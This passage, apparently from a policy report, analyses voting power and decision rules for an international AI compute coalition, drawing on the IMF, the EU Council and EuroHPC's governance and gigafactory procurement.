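The higher quota makes A better able to block decisions but less able to get them passed, and the Banzhaf index combines these two powers. The sociologist James Coleman separated them in 1971. Under the lower quota, A could defeat six of the eight winning coalitions by leaving, and could make six of the eight losing groups win by joining. Under the higher quota, it can defeat all four winning coalitions but rescue only four of the 12 losing groups. Coleman also measured how easily the whole body can act by the share of all possible groups that win, which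 here falls from 8 in 16 to 4 in 16. A state that mainly fears what its partners might do with a model would welcome this change, but one that wants to build something quickly would not. How high the quota should be depends on how much harm delay and being outvoted would do.

### Dividing a prize

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had proposed another measure in 1954. In their model, members join the yes side one at a time, in random order, and the member whose votes first bring the total up to the quota is pivotal. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

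Four states can line up in 24 orders. With a quota above 50, A is pivotal whenever it comes second or third. With a quota of two thirds, it is pivotal whenever it comes third or fourth. In both cases A is pivotal in 12 of the 24 orders, so its index stays at 1/2 and the others stay at 1/6.

The two indices disagree because the Banzhaf index measures a member's influence over what the group decides, while the Shapley–Shubik index measures its expected share of a fixed prize. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025) uses this distinction, which comes from the voting theorists Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover. If four states are dividing up machine time, A can demand a large share in return for its consent under either quota, and the Shapley–Shubik index fits better. If they are deciding whether to publish a model's weights,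 the Banzhaf index fits better because there is no prize to divide.

The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices can differ greatly when one member is much larger than the rest, which is quite likely in an AI coalition. Petróczy gives an example in which one member has 20% of the votes, 200 small members share the rest equally, and the quota is 50%. The large member's Banzhaf index is about 98%, while its Shapley–Shubik index is about 25%.

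If the small members all vote by coin toss, close to half of them vote yes almost every time, so the large member nearly always decides the outcome. In a random order, the large member is pivotal only if the small members ahead of it hold between 30% and 50% of the votes. That range covers 20 of the small members' 80 percentage points, so the large member is pivotal a quarter of the time. Petróczy prefers the Banzhaf index for such bodies, citing earlier work that found the other index understates the largest member's actual influence. But the 98% figure holds only if the small members vote independently. If they voted as a bloc, they would have 80% of the votes and the large member would have no power.

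### Penrose's square-root rule

Governments vote on behalf of populations of very different sizes. Penrose argued that for every citizen to count equally, a state's power should grow with the square root of its population.

A citizen's vote decides a national election only if everyone else splits evenly. If each of the others votes by coin toss, the chance of that is about √(2/(π*N*)), where *N* is the number of voters. The chance is 8% with 100 voters and 0.8% with 10,000, so a hundred times as many voters cuts it to a tenth. A citizen's influence on the coalition is this chance multiplied by her government's power there. For citizens of every state to have equal influence, each government's power must be proportional to √*N*.

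Pakistan, with about 3,500 times Dominica's population, should therefore have about 60 times its power. This is a compromise between one state, one vote and population weighting. The rule applies to power, not votes, so founders who allocated votes by the square root of population would still need to choose a quota at which each state's power roughly matched its share of the votes.

The coin-tossing assumption is the weak point, because people in the same country share a language, an economy and often an opinion. In work that Petróczy reviews, Claus Beisbart and Luc Bovens found that square-root weights are best when the interests of people within a country are unrelated. If everybody in a country wants the same thing, maximizing people's total welfare requires votes in proportion to population, while equalizing their expected welfare requires the same number of votes for every state. In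 other work she cites, weights are again proportional to population when countries differ from one another in a lasting way.

People in the same country would probably have related but not identical interests in shared AI infrastructure. Nearly everyone in a member state would suffer if the host cut off access, but a decision to train a cheaper customer-service model would divide employers and call-centre workers. Square-root weighting is therefore a reasonable starting point for negotiations, but the mathematics behind it does not prove that it is fair.

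### A vote worth nothing

The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, gave Luxembourg, one of its six founders, a vote that could not change a result. From 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each in its Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. The other five states' votes always added up to an even number, so they could never total 11 and leave Luxembourg to supply the twelfth.

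Luxembourg could be critical only if the other yes votes came to exactly 11. The other five states all had even numbers of votes, so their yes votes could never total 11. Luxembourg's Banzhaf index was therefore zero, even though it had 6% of the votes and only about 0.2% of the population.

This rule applied to proposals from the European Commission, which were the usual case. Other decisions also needed at least four states in favour, so Luxembourg's vote could be decisive if the big three needed a fourth state. Luxembourg also had a veto wherever the treaty required unanimity.

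Luxembourg gained power in 1973, when Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined. The total rose to 58 votes and the quota to 41. Luxembourg now had two votes, and its share fell from 5.9% to 3.4%. But the four largest states together had 40 votes, one short of the quota, so Luxembourg's two could carry a proposal they supported. Steven Brams and Paul Affuso called this the paradox of new members, in which an existing member can gain power when others join even though its share of the votes shrinks. Kovács and colleagues credit them with probably the first academic demonstration of Luxembourg's earlier powerlessness.

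Founders can find such accidents before they sign. Ten states can form only 1,024 groups, so founders can quickly check them all with a spreadsheet. The check is worth repeating whenever a member joins or leaves, or the weights change.

### A veto made by a threshold

The United States can veto the IMF's most important decisions, though this power isn't written into any rule. Most decisions of the IMF's Board of Governors need half the votes, but the most important need 85%. These include changing contributions, selling gold, issuing new reserve assets and expelling a member (IMF, 2016). By Petróczy's figures, the United States has 16.49% of the votes, so the other 190 members together have 83.51% and cannot reach 85% without it.

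No other member can block a proposal alone, but Japan, China and Germany could do so together, with 6.14%, 6.08% and 5.31% of the votes. They would form a blocking minority, a group just large enough to stop a decision.

The Banzhaf index changes as it did for state A, but by more. With a quota of 50%, the American index is 23.26%, well above the country's share of the votes. With a quota of 85%, it falls to 2.90%, the same as for Japan, China and Germany. Most winning coalitions only just reach such a high quota, so nearly all of them would fail if they lost any large member. The equal indices hide the most important practical difference between these states. The United States can block a decision alone, while enough other votes can make up for a Japanese refusal. Anyone who uses the index to compare voting rules should therefore list the vetoes separately.

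This veto has delayed an increase in members' contributions. In December 2023 the governors agreed to raise all contributions by half, subject to consent from members that provide 85% of the existing contributions. By late October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States, which provides about 17.4%, had not, and the others could not reach the threshold without it. The IMF later moved the deadline to 15 November 2026. IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* reports that in October 2025 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said his government was still working to get approval from Congress. By early December there was no public sign that the increase had taken effect. Reforms agreed in 2010 had waited for Congress until the end of 2015.

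The United States can also veto the removal of its own veto, because amending the IMF's founding treaty takes three fifths of the members with 85% of the votes. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States has let its share of the votes decline over the years to make room for new members, while taking care to keep the veto. This is rational, since under an 85% rule a 16% share blocks a decision just as well as a 30% share and costs less. Reformers now look for changes that would leave the veto in place. Boston University's *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula* calculates that basic votes, now 5.5% of the total, could rise to at most 14.3% without ending the American veto.

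A large contributor to an AI coalition could ask for the same arrangement without using the word veto. If it expected to pay for 30% of the project, it could propose a quota of 75%, and its partners might see this only as a sensible demand for broad agreement. China similarly holds 26.4% of the votes at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, just enough to block the bank's biggest decisions, which need 75%.

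### The EU Council's double majority

The Council of the EU, where ministers from the 27 member states vote on laws, no longer uses negotiated voting weights. Most decisions now need the support of at least 55% of the states (15 of 27) that together have at least 65% of the EU's population. Tax, security and some other matters still require unanimity.

A proposal can fail because too few states support it or because those states have too little of the population. The 13 smallest states have under 10% of the population between them, but they can block any proposal because only 14 states would remain, one too few to pass it. Germany and France together have 34% of the population, so if Ireland joined them, the remaining states would fall below 65%. The treaty prevents these three from blocking a proposal by requiring at least four states in a blocking minority. Kovács and colleagues leave this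 rule out of their calculations because it hardly ever matters. An earlier study they cite found that it changes the result for only 19 of the 134 million groups that 27 states can form.

Their figures for a few of the states show what the double majority does to power.

| State | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 12.21% | 18.14% | 18.81% |
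| France | 10.08% | 13.60% | 15.18% |
| Poland | 6.21% | 6.64% | 8.20% |
| Netherlands | 3.79% | 3.60% | 3.97% |
| Denmark | 2.39% | 1.70% | 1.32% |
| Luxembourg | 1.75% | 0.85% | 0.15% |
| Malta | 1.74% | 0.83% | 0.12% |

Luxembourg's voting power has risen well above zero, but middle-sized states do less well, at least by Penrose's standard. The square-root rule would give Germany about 2.2 times the power of the Netherlands, and the Netherlands 5.8 times the power of Malta. The actual Banzhaf ratios are 3.2 and 2.2, so the Netherlands has less power relative to both Germany and Malta than the rule would give it. The population count favours the largest states, the count of states favours the smallest, and nothing in the system specially favours those in between. Many of the states likely to join an AI coalition, including the Netherlands, would be in this position.

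New members would shift power again even if the voting rules stayed the same. If six Western Balkan states joined, the number of states needed would rise from 15 to 19, while the population would grow by only 3.9%. Kovács and colleagues find that the smallest existing members would gain power and the largest would lose it. If Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia also joined, every current member would have less power than it has today.

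### What the indices leave out

Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis made the main case against power indices in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (1999). The indices treat every group of states as possible, and the Banzhaf index treats them all as equally likely, whereas real governments have known positions and regular allies. The indices also leave out who writes the proposals. Under most EU procedures the Commission writes them, and ministers find it easier to accept its text than to change it.

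Both objections apply to the four states. If B, C and D agree on everything, A loses every vote under the lower quota, whatever its index. To see the effect of the agenda, suppose no machine time is currently set aside for public research. B would like to set aside 60%, C 40%, A 20% and D 10%, and each state prefers whichever option is closer to its own. If A writes the proposal, it can ask for 20%, and B and C will vote for it because they prefer 20% to zero. If C writes it and nobody may amend it, C can ask for 39%, almost exactly what it wants, even though its index is 1/6. A will agree, since 39 is 19 points from its ideal and zero is 20 points away.

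Formal votes may also be a poor guide to who has power. The IMF's executive board rarely votes and tries to reach consensus, according to Forethought. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* describes how the IMF scaled back its work on climate and gender under American pressure, and reportedly dropped a candidate for chief economist who had criticised President Trump's tariffs. The American veto may have strengthened that pressure, but no voting-power index would have predicted these results.

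Defenders of the indices reply that founders have to judge a rule before they know what members will want. A coalition's treaty may last for decades, while governments change every few years, and nobody can predict all their future disputes. A rule designed around today's alliances would build them into the treaty. These defenders therefore consider it a strength that the indices leave out preferences and measure only the power that comes from the rule itself.

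I find no fault with this reply as far as it concerns passing disagreements, but some interests in an AI coalition will last.

The host state will keep hosting, and a state that makes chips will keep wanting to sell them, so the reply is weaker for disputes over access and exports than for disputes over which model to train next.

Researchers have tried to build preferences into the indices, with mixed results. Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén, whose work Kovács and colleagues summarise, found that the standard indices come close to a strategic measure of power in the EU if the Commission's aims resemble those of the member states. This finding doesn't support using the indices where whoever sets the agenda has different aims. Fuad Aleskerov and colleagues added political and regional ties to a model of the IMF's executive board. Petróczy reports that this model gave the group of countries led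 by the Netherlands more power than the United States under the 85% rule, although only the United States has a veto. This makes it hard to trust the refined indices more than the simple ones.

Founders can instead repeat the simple calculation with likely blocs voting as one. Kovács and colleagues did this for France and Germany. Voting as a bloc lowers the two countries' combined Banzhaf index from 22.3% to 18.4%, but raises their combined Shapley–Shubik index from 31.7% to 41.1%. The indices also differ on whether Germany is more powerful than a bloc of Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. It is safer to ask which blocs could pass a proposal alone and which could stop one, because those answers do not depend on the choice of index.

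## How hard should it be to reach a decision, and who decides from day to day?

Once founders know which blocs could pass or stop a proposal under a given quota, they still have to decide how high to set it. The economists Buchanan and Tullock (1999) gave the standard answer in *The Calculus of Consent*, first published in 1962. They imagine a person choosing a voting rule before she knows which side of future votes she will be on. She expects to bear external costs, which are her losses when others pass something against her interests, and decision costs, which are the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement. A higher quota lowers the external costs, which reach zero under unanimity because she can block anything. But it raises the decision costs, especially near unanimity, where every member knows that the rest need its consent and can hold out for concessions. The best quota minimizes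 the sum of the two costs, and it can differ from one type of decision to another.

Posner and Sykes (2014) apply this trade-off to states in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*. According to Forethought's summary, they predict that states with similar interests will choose lower quotas, presumably because a majority of similar states is unlikely to pass anything that badly hurts the rest. The chip makers, host states and paying customers in an AI coalition would not have similar interests.

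Posner and Sykes find all the main voting systems unsatisfactory and suggest quadratic voting, in which *n* votes cost *n*² units. Each extra vote costs more than the last, so a state that cares three times as much as another buys about three times as many votes, for example paying nine units for three votes while the other pays one unit for one. They concede that the system may be too unusual for states to adopt soon. Quadratic voting would also favour rich states unless every member received the same budget of voting credits.

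### The price of a higher quota

Suppose each of nine members agrees to a proposal with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If all nine must agree, the proposal passes with probability 0.9⁹, or 39%. With 39 members, about the size of WAICO, the probability of unanimous agreement falls to 0.9³⁹, which is under 2%. If only six of the nine must agree, the proposal passes about 99% of the time.

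| Votes needed, out of nine | Chance that a proposal passes | Chance that it passes against a given member's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.9% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 99.2% | 9.6% |
| 7 | 94.7% | 8.1% |
| 8 | 77.5% | 4.3% |
| 9 | 38.7% | 0% |

Each member opposes one proposal in ten, so it can be outvoted on at most 10% of them. Raising the requirement from five votes to six adds little protection. The last two increases provide most of the protection, but they also block most of the proposals.

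Whether the protection is worth the price depends on how much a member loses when the others outvote it. If each supporter of a proposal gains *g*, each opponent loses *h*, and *k* of the nine members are in favour, the group as a whole benefits when *kg* is larger than (9 − *k*)*h*. Rearranged, this gives

*k*/9 > *h*/(*g* + *h*)

The right-hand side is the share of members that should have to agree. It is one half if gains and losses are equal, and two thirds if an opponent loses twice what a supporter gains. Among nine members, unanimity makes sense only if the loss is more than eight times the gain. The formula leaves out the time and effort of bargaining, which is a reason to set the quota somewhat lower. It also adds up gains and losses across states, and a state that expects to lose every time has no reason to accept that.

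In practice, members' votes are not independent, because allies read the same intelligence reports and drafters change a text until doubtful governments accept it. If all nine members always voted the same way, unanimity would succeed 90% of the time instead of 39%. Other kinds of dependence make agreement harder. A host state that opposes every plan to send model weights abroad will block all of them under unanimity. The veto also changes how members behave, since a state that would have accepted a proposal under majority rule may refuse it to win a concession. The 39% therefore illustrates how quickly small chances of refusal add up, but it doesn't predict how often a real coalition would agree.

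The calculation also assumes that outvoted states comply. Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli drop this assumption in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*. In their model, nobody can force a state to follow a vote, so an outvoted state complies only if it values future cooperation more than getting its way now. Unanimity is best under a wide range of conditions, because no state has to act against its will. Majority rule does better in organisations that make decisions often, where a state that defies one decision puts many later ones at risk, and among members whose preferences tend to agree.

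A coalition that allocates machine time every week would be busy in this sense, so majority rule could work for allocation. It is less likely to work for a decision that one member cares about more than years of future cooperation, especially if that member hosts the machines.

### What happens when members cannot agree

The effect of a quota depends on the default, meaning what happens if too few members agree. A unanimity rule lets any one member stop a system if members must agree to run it, or keep it running if they must agree to stop it. More generally, when a change needs *q* of *n* votes, any *n* − *q* + 1 members can preserve the default. With a quota of six out of nine, any four can do so.

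World trade law has used both defaults. Under GATT, the earlier trade agreement, members could adopt a dispute ruling only by consensus, so the losing state could block it. Since 1995 the World Trade Organization has adopted rulings unless all members, including the winner, agree to reject them. But appointing appeal judges still required consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a case. A losing state could then stall a ruling by filing an appeal that could not be heard. A coalition can likewise lose the benefit of carefully chosen defaults if one member can block the appointment of the people who apply them.

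The frequency of votes also matters. If a year-long training run needs unanimous renewal every month, and each of nine members is 99% likely to agree each time, the run has only about a one-in-three chance of passing all twelve votes. If the run instead continues until members vote to stop it, each member's 1% chance of disagreeing hardly matters.

For computing time, the worst default is that nobody gets any until everyone agrees, because the machines would stand idle while their chips lost value. Carrying over last year's shares avoids this, but members who did well last year could then refuse to negotiate. It seems better to apply a fixed formula automatically and let a simple majority change it. Changing the formula moves hours from some members to others, so gains and losses are roughly equal. A permanent minority might still lose every year, which is a reason to guarantee each member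 a minimum share.

A safety halt needs a much lower quota. Suppose a training run is dangerous and each of nine members recognises this with probability 0.9. If stopping the run requires unanimity, they stop it 39% of the time, and if any one member can stop it, they almost always do. But if each member also has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe run, letting any one member stop a run would halt 37% of safe runs. A quota of three would halt fewer than 1% of safe runs and still catch almost every dangerous one.

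Those results depend heavily on members judging independently. Members that all rely on the developers' own tests would probably miss the same dangers, so a low quota is more useful if several members can test the model themselves. A low quota can also be abused, since three members could halt a run to gain leverage in a budget dispute.

Publishing model weights is irreversible, so it calls for the opposite rule to a halt, with a high quota and the weights kept private by default. Objectors could also each lose many times what each supporter gains, in which case the formula recommends near-unanimity. A high quota protects nobody if members can publish alone. If nine states each held a copy, and each had a 5% chance of releasing it, the chance that at least one would is again 37%.

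Admitting a member is also hard to reverse, and it changes the voting power of every existing member. If members can't agree, the applicant should normally stay out. But a unanimity rule lets one member demand that the applicant first settle an unrelated dispute. The World Trade Organization's rules require a two-thirds majority, while ITER, the international fusion project, requires unanimity, according to Forethought. A coalition whose members hold model weights has more reason to be as cautious as ITER than one whose members only buy access.

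A quota can also fall over time. In the early years of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. Forethought reports that after 60 days the additional share fell to 8.5%, which the United States could get without Europe. The Europeans could therefore delay a decision for two months while they bargained, but could not block it permanently. A falling quota suits a dispute over which chips to buy better than one over releasing a model, where the majority could simply wait until it no longer needed the objectors' votes.

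### The rules founders have chosen

Founders' choice of voting rule has depended strongly on how many states take part and what the organisation does. Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, examined 266 intergovernmental organisations created between 1944 and 2005, about 80% of those founded in the period. They classified each organisation by the voting rule its highest body originally used for ordinary policy decisions (unanimity, majority or weighted voting). They then estimated how the choice of rule varied with the organisation's size, subject and founders.

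Organisations with more founding members are less likely to require unanimity. For an organisation with no economic or security role and no major power among its founders, the estimated chance of a unanimity rule is about 50% with five founders and 25% with 15. With more than 40 founders, it is close to zero, and the chance of majority voting exceeds 90%.

Having a security role raises the chance that an organization requires unanimity by 48 percentage points. Being a bank or fund raises the chance that it uses weighted voting by 76 points, and having a major power among its founders raises that chance by eight points. How democratic the founders were made no significant difference.

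A shared AI project would resemble a security organisation in what its product could do and a development bank in what it cost, so these patterns point towards both unanimity and weighted voting. Founders can combine the two. ITER uses weighted votes but, in Forethought's account, requires unanimity for its budget, cost shares and the election of its director-general. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board needs only a two-thirds majority to settle the budget and elect a director.

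Blake and Payton's figures show what founders wanted but don't measure how well it worked. Their method also assigns each organisation a single rule and counts consensus as unanimity, although a body can use several rules and may allow a vote when consensus fails.

### What to leave to a director

Voting is too slow for most decisions, even with a low quota. Somebody has to decide which job runs tonight, whether to replace a failing rack of chips, and whether to suspend an account that seems to belong to an attacker. Hooghe and Marks (2014) distinguish pooling, where states give up their individual vetoes and decide jointly, from delegation, where they hand decisions to an independent body. A coalition would probably need both, with governments jointly setting the budget and access rules and a director applying them.

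It is hard to define in advance which decisions are routine. Changing the order of jobs usually is, but not if it delays one member's defence ministry for a month. Members could cap what the director may spend, require written reasons, and keep a right to review any decision within, say, two weeks. The default for that review also matters. If the director's decision stands unless six of nine members object, any four can keep it in force, but if it lapses unless six approve, any four can block it.

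The usual argument against a strong director is that officials seek bigger budgets and more influence, and distant governments cannot easily check on them. Ranjit Lall, in *Beyond Institutional Design*, argues that the greater danger comes from the governments. They create an organisation to serve a common interest, but each then has reasons to steer it towards its own. If he is right, organisations whose staff have more freedom should perform better.

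Lall tested this on 53 organisations that the British, Australian, Dutch, Swedish and Danish governments had assessed between 2008 and 2013. Most of these assessments covered results, cost control and accountability. He asked the organisations who proposes policies, drafts the budget and prepares the agenda, and whether the governing body decides by majority. He combined their answers with the share of their funding that came from non-state sources to make an index of actual autonomy, with a maximum of six points. He built a second index from the same features as set out in the written rules.

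Organisations with more actual autonomy tended to perform better. Each additional point of actual autonomy was associated with a performance rating about 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and the relationship was statistically significant in five of Lall's six main models. Formal autonomy had no significant relationship with performance in any of them. The two autonomy indices were only weakly correlated (*r* = 0.35), so the formal rules were a poor guide to who ran an organisation in practice.

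He compares two UN food agencies in Rome, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP), which had similar mandates and about 4,000 staff each. The founders of both meant them to have strong secretariats. At the FAO, committees of government delegates came to write the main policies and most of the agenda, while at the WFP the staff kept both tasks. Among 50 organisations that Britain or Australia rated, the WFP had the eighth-highest average score and the FAO the fifth-lowest. During the Cold War, the WFP sent food to Soviet allies such as Cuba and Vietnam over the objections of the United States, its largest donor. Part of the gap in ratings may arise because food deliveries are easier to count than the effects of advice and statistics.

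It is also possible that governments leave successful organisations alone, so that good performance leads to autonomy and not the reverse. To address this, Lall used the technical complexity of an organisation's work to predict its autonomy, and got similar results. But he acknowledges that he can't rule out a direct effect of complexity on performance. Voting is also only one of the six parts of his index, so the study doesn't show how much majority rule contributes by itself.

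*Who performs better?* (Panke, Polat and Hohlstein, 2022), a survey on 49 organisations, points the same way. Respondents thought organisations with autonomous secretariats were better at solving problems. According to Forethought's summary of the study, organisations with consensus rules scored lower. Respondents judged legitimacy largely by other features, such as whether non-state groups had access to decision-making. However, the respondents worked at international organisations and may be inclined to think well of independent staff.

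These findings are decent evidence for letting a director run the machines without constant interference, but much weaker evidence for letting a director choose which models to train or release. More than three quarters of the organisations Lall studied work in development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or health, where governments can usually correct a bad programme the following year.

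### Emergency powers

A director who discovers that someone is copying the model weights cannot wait for nine governments to vote. The coalition could let the director halt a run or cut a connection at once, provided that members hear the reasons within a day. Someone must then decide how long the halt lasts.

If the director's halt lapses after a week, members that want to continue need only wait. If it lasts until six of the nine members vote to resume, the director and any four members can stop the project indefinitely. A compromise would stop the run for a week and extend the halt only if three members vote to do so, with a new vote every month. The director should need the members' consent to order a second halt on the same evidence, since otherwise the director could get around the time limit by repeating the order.

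Emergency powers to stop something are generally safer than powers to start something, such as moving the weights to another country or buying equipment without a tender. But switching off a model that hospitals use could hurt patients within hours, whereas halting a training run mostly wastes money and time. A coalition would do well to write separate rules for training and for services.

### Why members rarely vote

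Many international bodies with elaborate voting rules, like the IMF's executive board, seldom vote. They decide by consensus, which means the chair declares a decision adopted if no member formally objects. Consensus is less demanding than unanimity because a government that dislikes a decision can stay silent.

Blake and Payton argue that formal votes are rare because governments can usually predict the result, so the likely losers accept a small concession, or nothing, instead of forcing a vote. At the IMF, consensus means that directors with enough votes to pass a decision support it. The Inter-American Development Bank also decides mostly by consensus, but has dropped loan proposals that would have failed in a formal vote. On this account, the quota still shapes the outcome when no vote is held, because members bargain with the likely result in mind.

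The FAO is a harder case for this explanation. Its constitution provides for majority votes, yet Lall found that its governing bodies almost always decided by consensus, even on some matters where the rules demand a two-thirds vote. His history of the agency suggests that this was because a majority could not force the rich states, which paid most of the bills, to fund what it approved. Developing countries gained influence in the 1960s and 1970s as membership grew, and asked for more food aid and field programmes. The rich states didn't want to fund these, and from 1980 they delayed or withheld contributions and sometimes threatened to leave.

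NATO has no voting procedure for settling disagreements among its members. In March 2011, as Blake and Payton recount, France wanted to keep political control of the air campaign in Libya outside the alliance, while Turkey wanted NATO to take charge so that Turkey could restrain France. When France refused, Turkey blocked NATO's planning. But France, Britain and the United States had already begun bombing as a separate coalition, so Turkey's veto could delay NATO but could not stop the war. Members of an AI coalition could similarly carry on outside it if they owned enough compute.

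The World Food Programme's board has found a workable middle course. It usually decides by consensus but often takes majority votes on politically sensitive matters, so members know that refusing to agree may not block a decision. An AI coalition could set a date after which any member may call a vote. Without such a deadline, a rule like WAICO's, which allows a vote once every effort at consensus has failed, lets a reluctant member ask for another round of talks.

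## How do the states that share Europe's AI supercomputers decide?

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a body the EU created under its own law to run a programme with partners, combines many of the rules described so far. Its board must seek consensus before voting, and the weight of each vote depends on the decision. EuroHPC began in 2018, and its current founding law is the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021). In January 2026, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* amended that law so that EuroHPC could support much larger AI sites, called gigafactories.

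EuroHPC's fastest machine, JUPITER in Germany, came fifth in the November 2026 ranking of the world's supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A second machine of the same class, Alice Recoque, should arrive in 2027. EuroHPC also has a network of 19 "AI factories", some still under construction, which give companies and researchers computing time and support. According to the preamble to the 2026 amendment, even the best of these are suited mainly to mid-range models. By its estimate, the next frontier models will need sites with at least three to four times as many advanced processors.

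### Who votes on what

EuroHPC's members are the EU itself, 39 states and a few industry associations. The associations can attend board meetings but not vote. The states are all 27 EU countries and 12 from outside the EU. Canada became the twelfth on 30 October 2026 (EuroHPC JU, *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*, 2026).

The European Commission represents the EU on the Governing Board and casts half of the votes as a block. The states share the other half, and how they divide it depends on the decision.

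| Decision | Which states vote | Support needed besides the Commission's |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting members, the administrative budget, the director, access to the EU's time on supercomputers | All 39, equally | Half of the states (20) |
| Which supercomputers to buy, who hosts them, which gigafactories to support | The 27 EU states | 55% of them (15) with 65% of their population |
| Tenders for a particular supercomputer, its sale or transfer, and the public oversight body of a particular gigafactory | Those that pay for it, in proportion to payment | Half of these states' votes, to reach 75% of the total |
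| Research, skills, networks and international cooperation | All 39 equally, then the 27 EU states | 55% of the 39 (22), then the same double majority as for purchases |

The Commission can block any decision but cannot pass one alone. Most of the voting rules explicitly require its vote, and where the requirement is 75% of all votes, the states together hold only 50%. Except under the double majority, absent states are counted in the total, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote.

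The double majority resembles the one in the Council of the EU, but the 2021 regulation leaves out the Council's rule that it takes at least four states to block a decision. Germany, France and Ireland could therefore block a purchase that the Commission and the other 24 EU states wanted.

Under the voting rule for particular machines, a state gains a veto once it pays more than half of the states' share of the cost. Suppose states A, B and C pay €125 million, €75 million and €50 million towards a supercomputer. They have 25%, 15% and 10% of the votes, and the Commission has 50%. Choosing a supplier requires 75%, so the Commission needs either A or both B and C. If A paid one euro more, the Commission, B and C would fall just short of 75%, and A would have a veto. If one state pays the states' entire share, it and the Commission must agree on every decision about the machine.

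The Commission keeps half of the votes even when the EU pays much less than half of the cost. States can probably accept this more easily from the Commission than from another state, because the Commission has no national industry to favour and the states help set its budget. A coalition outside the EU would have no obvious equivalent to the Commission.

Each state can veto the use of its national contribution for applicants on its territory. A member that fails to pay what it promised loses its votes until it pays, and the board can expel it.

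An executive director runs EuroHPC from day to day. The board appoints the director from a list that the Commission draws up. It can dismiss the director only if the Commission proposes it, so states that wanted a director removed would first have to persuade the Commission.

### Who owns the machines and who runs them

EuroHPC owns its most powerful supercomputers outright, even though the EU pays at most half of their purchase and running costs. The host state pays the rest, alone or with other states in a hosting consortium. For mid-range machines, the EU pays up to 35%, and EuroHPC shares ownership with the host state or consortium. After at least five years, the board can transfer a top machine to the centre that runs it, which then pays EuroHPC the machine's remaining value.

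All of these supercomputers must be located in EU states. A state that wins one must wait at least five years before it can compete for the next generation, which spreads the machines across more states. Independent experts assess the bids, partly on cost, experience and security, and the board then chooses the hosts.

Before buying a supercomputer, EuroHPC signs a hosting agreement with the chosen computing centre. The centre must meet an agreed standard of service, protect users' data and give the EU's users access on the board's terms. It must also arrange an audit of its running costs and the computing hours used, and report to the board every January. EU law governs the agreement, and the host state's law fills any gaps. Disputes go to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

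The court is probably the hardest part of this arrangement to copy. The host physically controls the machine, but EU states already accept the court's rulings on many other subjects, so a host that defied it over a supercomputer would risk much more than the supercomputer. States from several continents would have to create a court for their project or use an existing one, and a host might feel less bound by it.

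### How they divide computing time

The EU's share of a supercomputer's computing time equals its share of the total cost, up to 50% for top machines and 35% for mid-range ones. The rest goes to the host state or, if a consortium hosts the machine, to its member states, which agree among themselves how to divide it.

The EU's share is open to users in every EU state and in countries associated with the relevant EU programmes, whether or not their governments helped pay for the machine. EuroHPC allocates most of it through peer review of proposed projects. Public-sector users pay nothing, and small companies can also get free computing time for their own innovation. Other users with free computing time must openly share what they learn. Commercial users pay market prices and can use at most a fifth of the EU's share, which is 10% of the total time on a machine where the EU has half the hours.

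This is a workable way to resolve the conflict between contribution and need. Those who paid for a machine get time in proportion to what they paid, while researchers in states that could not afford one can compete for the EU's share of the time. The board also monitors how much of the EU's share goes to users in each state and can adjust access or offer extra training, but skilled applicants from rich countries may still win most of the hours.

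The Commission can override the queue in an emergency, or when it considers a use essential to the EU's security and defence. The director must then grant direct access, on conditions the board has set in advance. The 2021 text said that use of the machines should focus on civilian applications, but the 2026 amendment leaves out that phrase. Military use may cause disagreement, because states don't vote on each request.

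### From call to contract: the AI gigafactories

A gigafactory is a site large enough to train very large AI models and run them for many users. The Council had to change EuroHPC's founding law before EuroHPC could support any gigafactories. The European Parliament had only a right to be consulted, which it used in its *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025). The Council opened a written vote on 15 January 2026 and closed it the next day with every government in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *CM 1243/26* (2026).

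Under the amendment, EuroHPC selects the sites through a joint procurement with national authorities, and states must commit their money before the call for bids opens. Eighteen EU states signed the procurement agreement. The Brussels Times lists them as the six Nordic and Baltic members (Sweden, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania), Germany, France, Ireland, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Greece, Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary and Croatia.

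The call opened on 30 July 2026, for up to seven sites. Groups of companies, public bodies and investors can bid to host a site in one country or several linked sites in different countries. Independent experts and a financial institution assess the bids on technical quality, likely benefit to Europe and financial soundness. The board then picks the winners by double majority, and EuroHPC signs a hosting agreement with each. The Commission hoped to announce the awards by early 2027, start construction that year and have the sites working within 18 months of signing.

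All 27 EU states vote on the winning bids, including the nine that did not sign. The 18 signatories have about 85% of the EU's population and could outvote the other nine, but they are also competing with each other. The voting rule does not make a state with its own bid abstain, so any such requirement would have to come from the board's separate rules on conflicts of interest.

The EU's contribution can be worth at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match it. The companies pay for everything else, including running costs. The call sets these limits on EU money:

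| Size of site | Number of sites | EU money per site, first phase | EU money per site, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Up to 4 | €100 million | €400 million |
| Large | Up to 3 | €200 million | €800 million |

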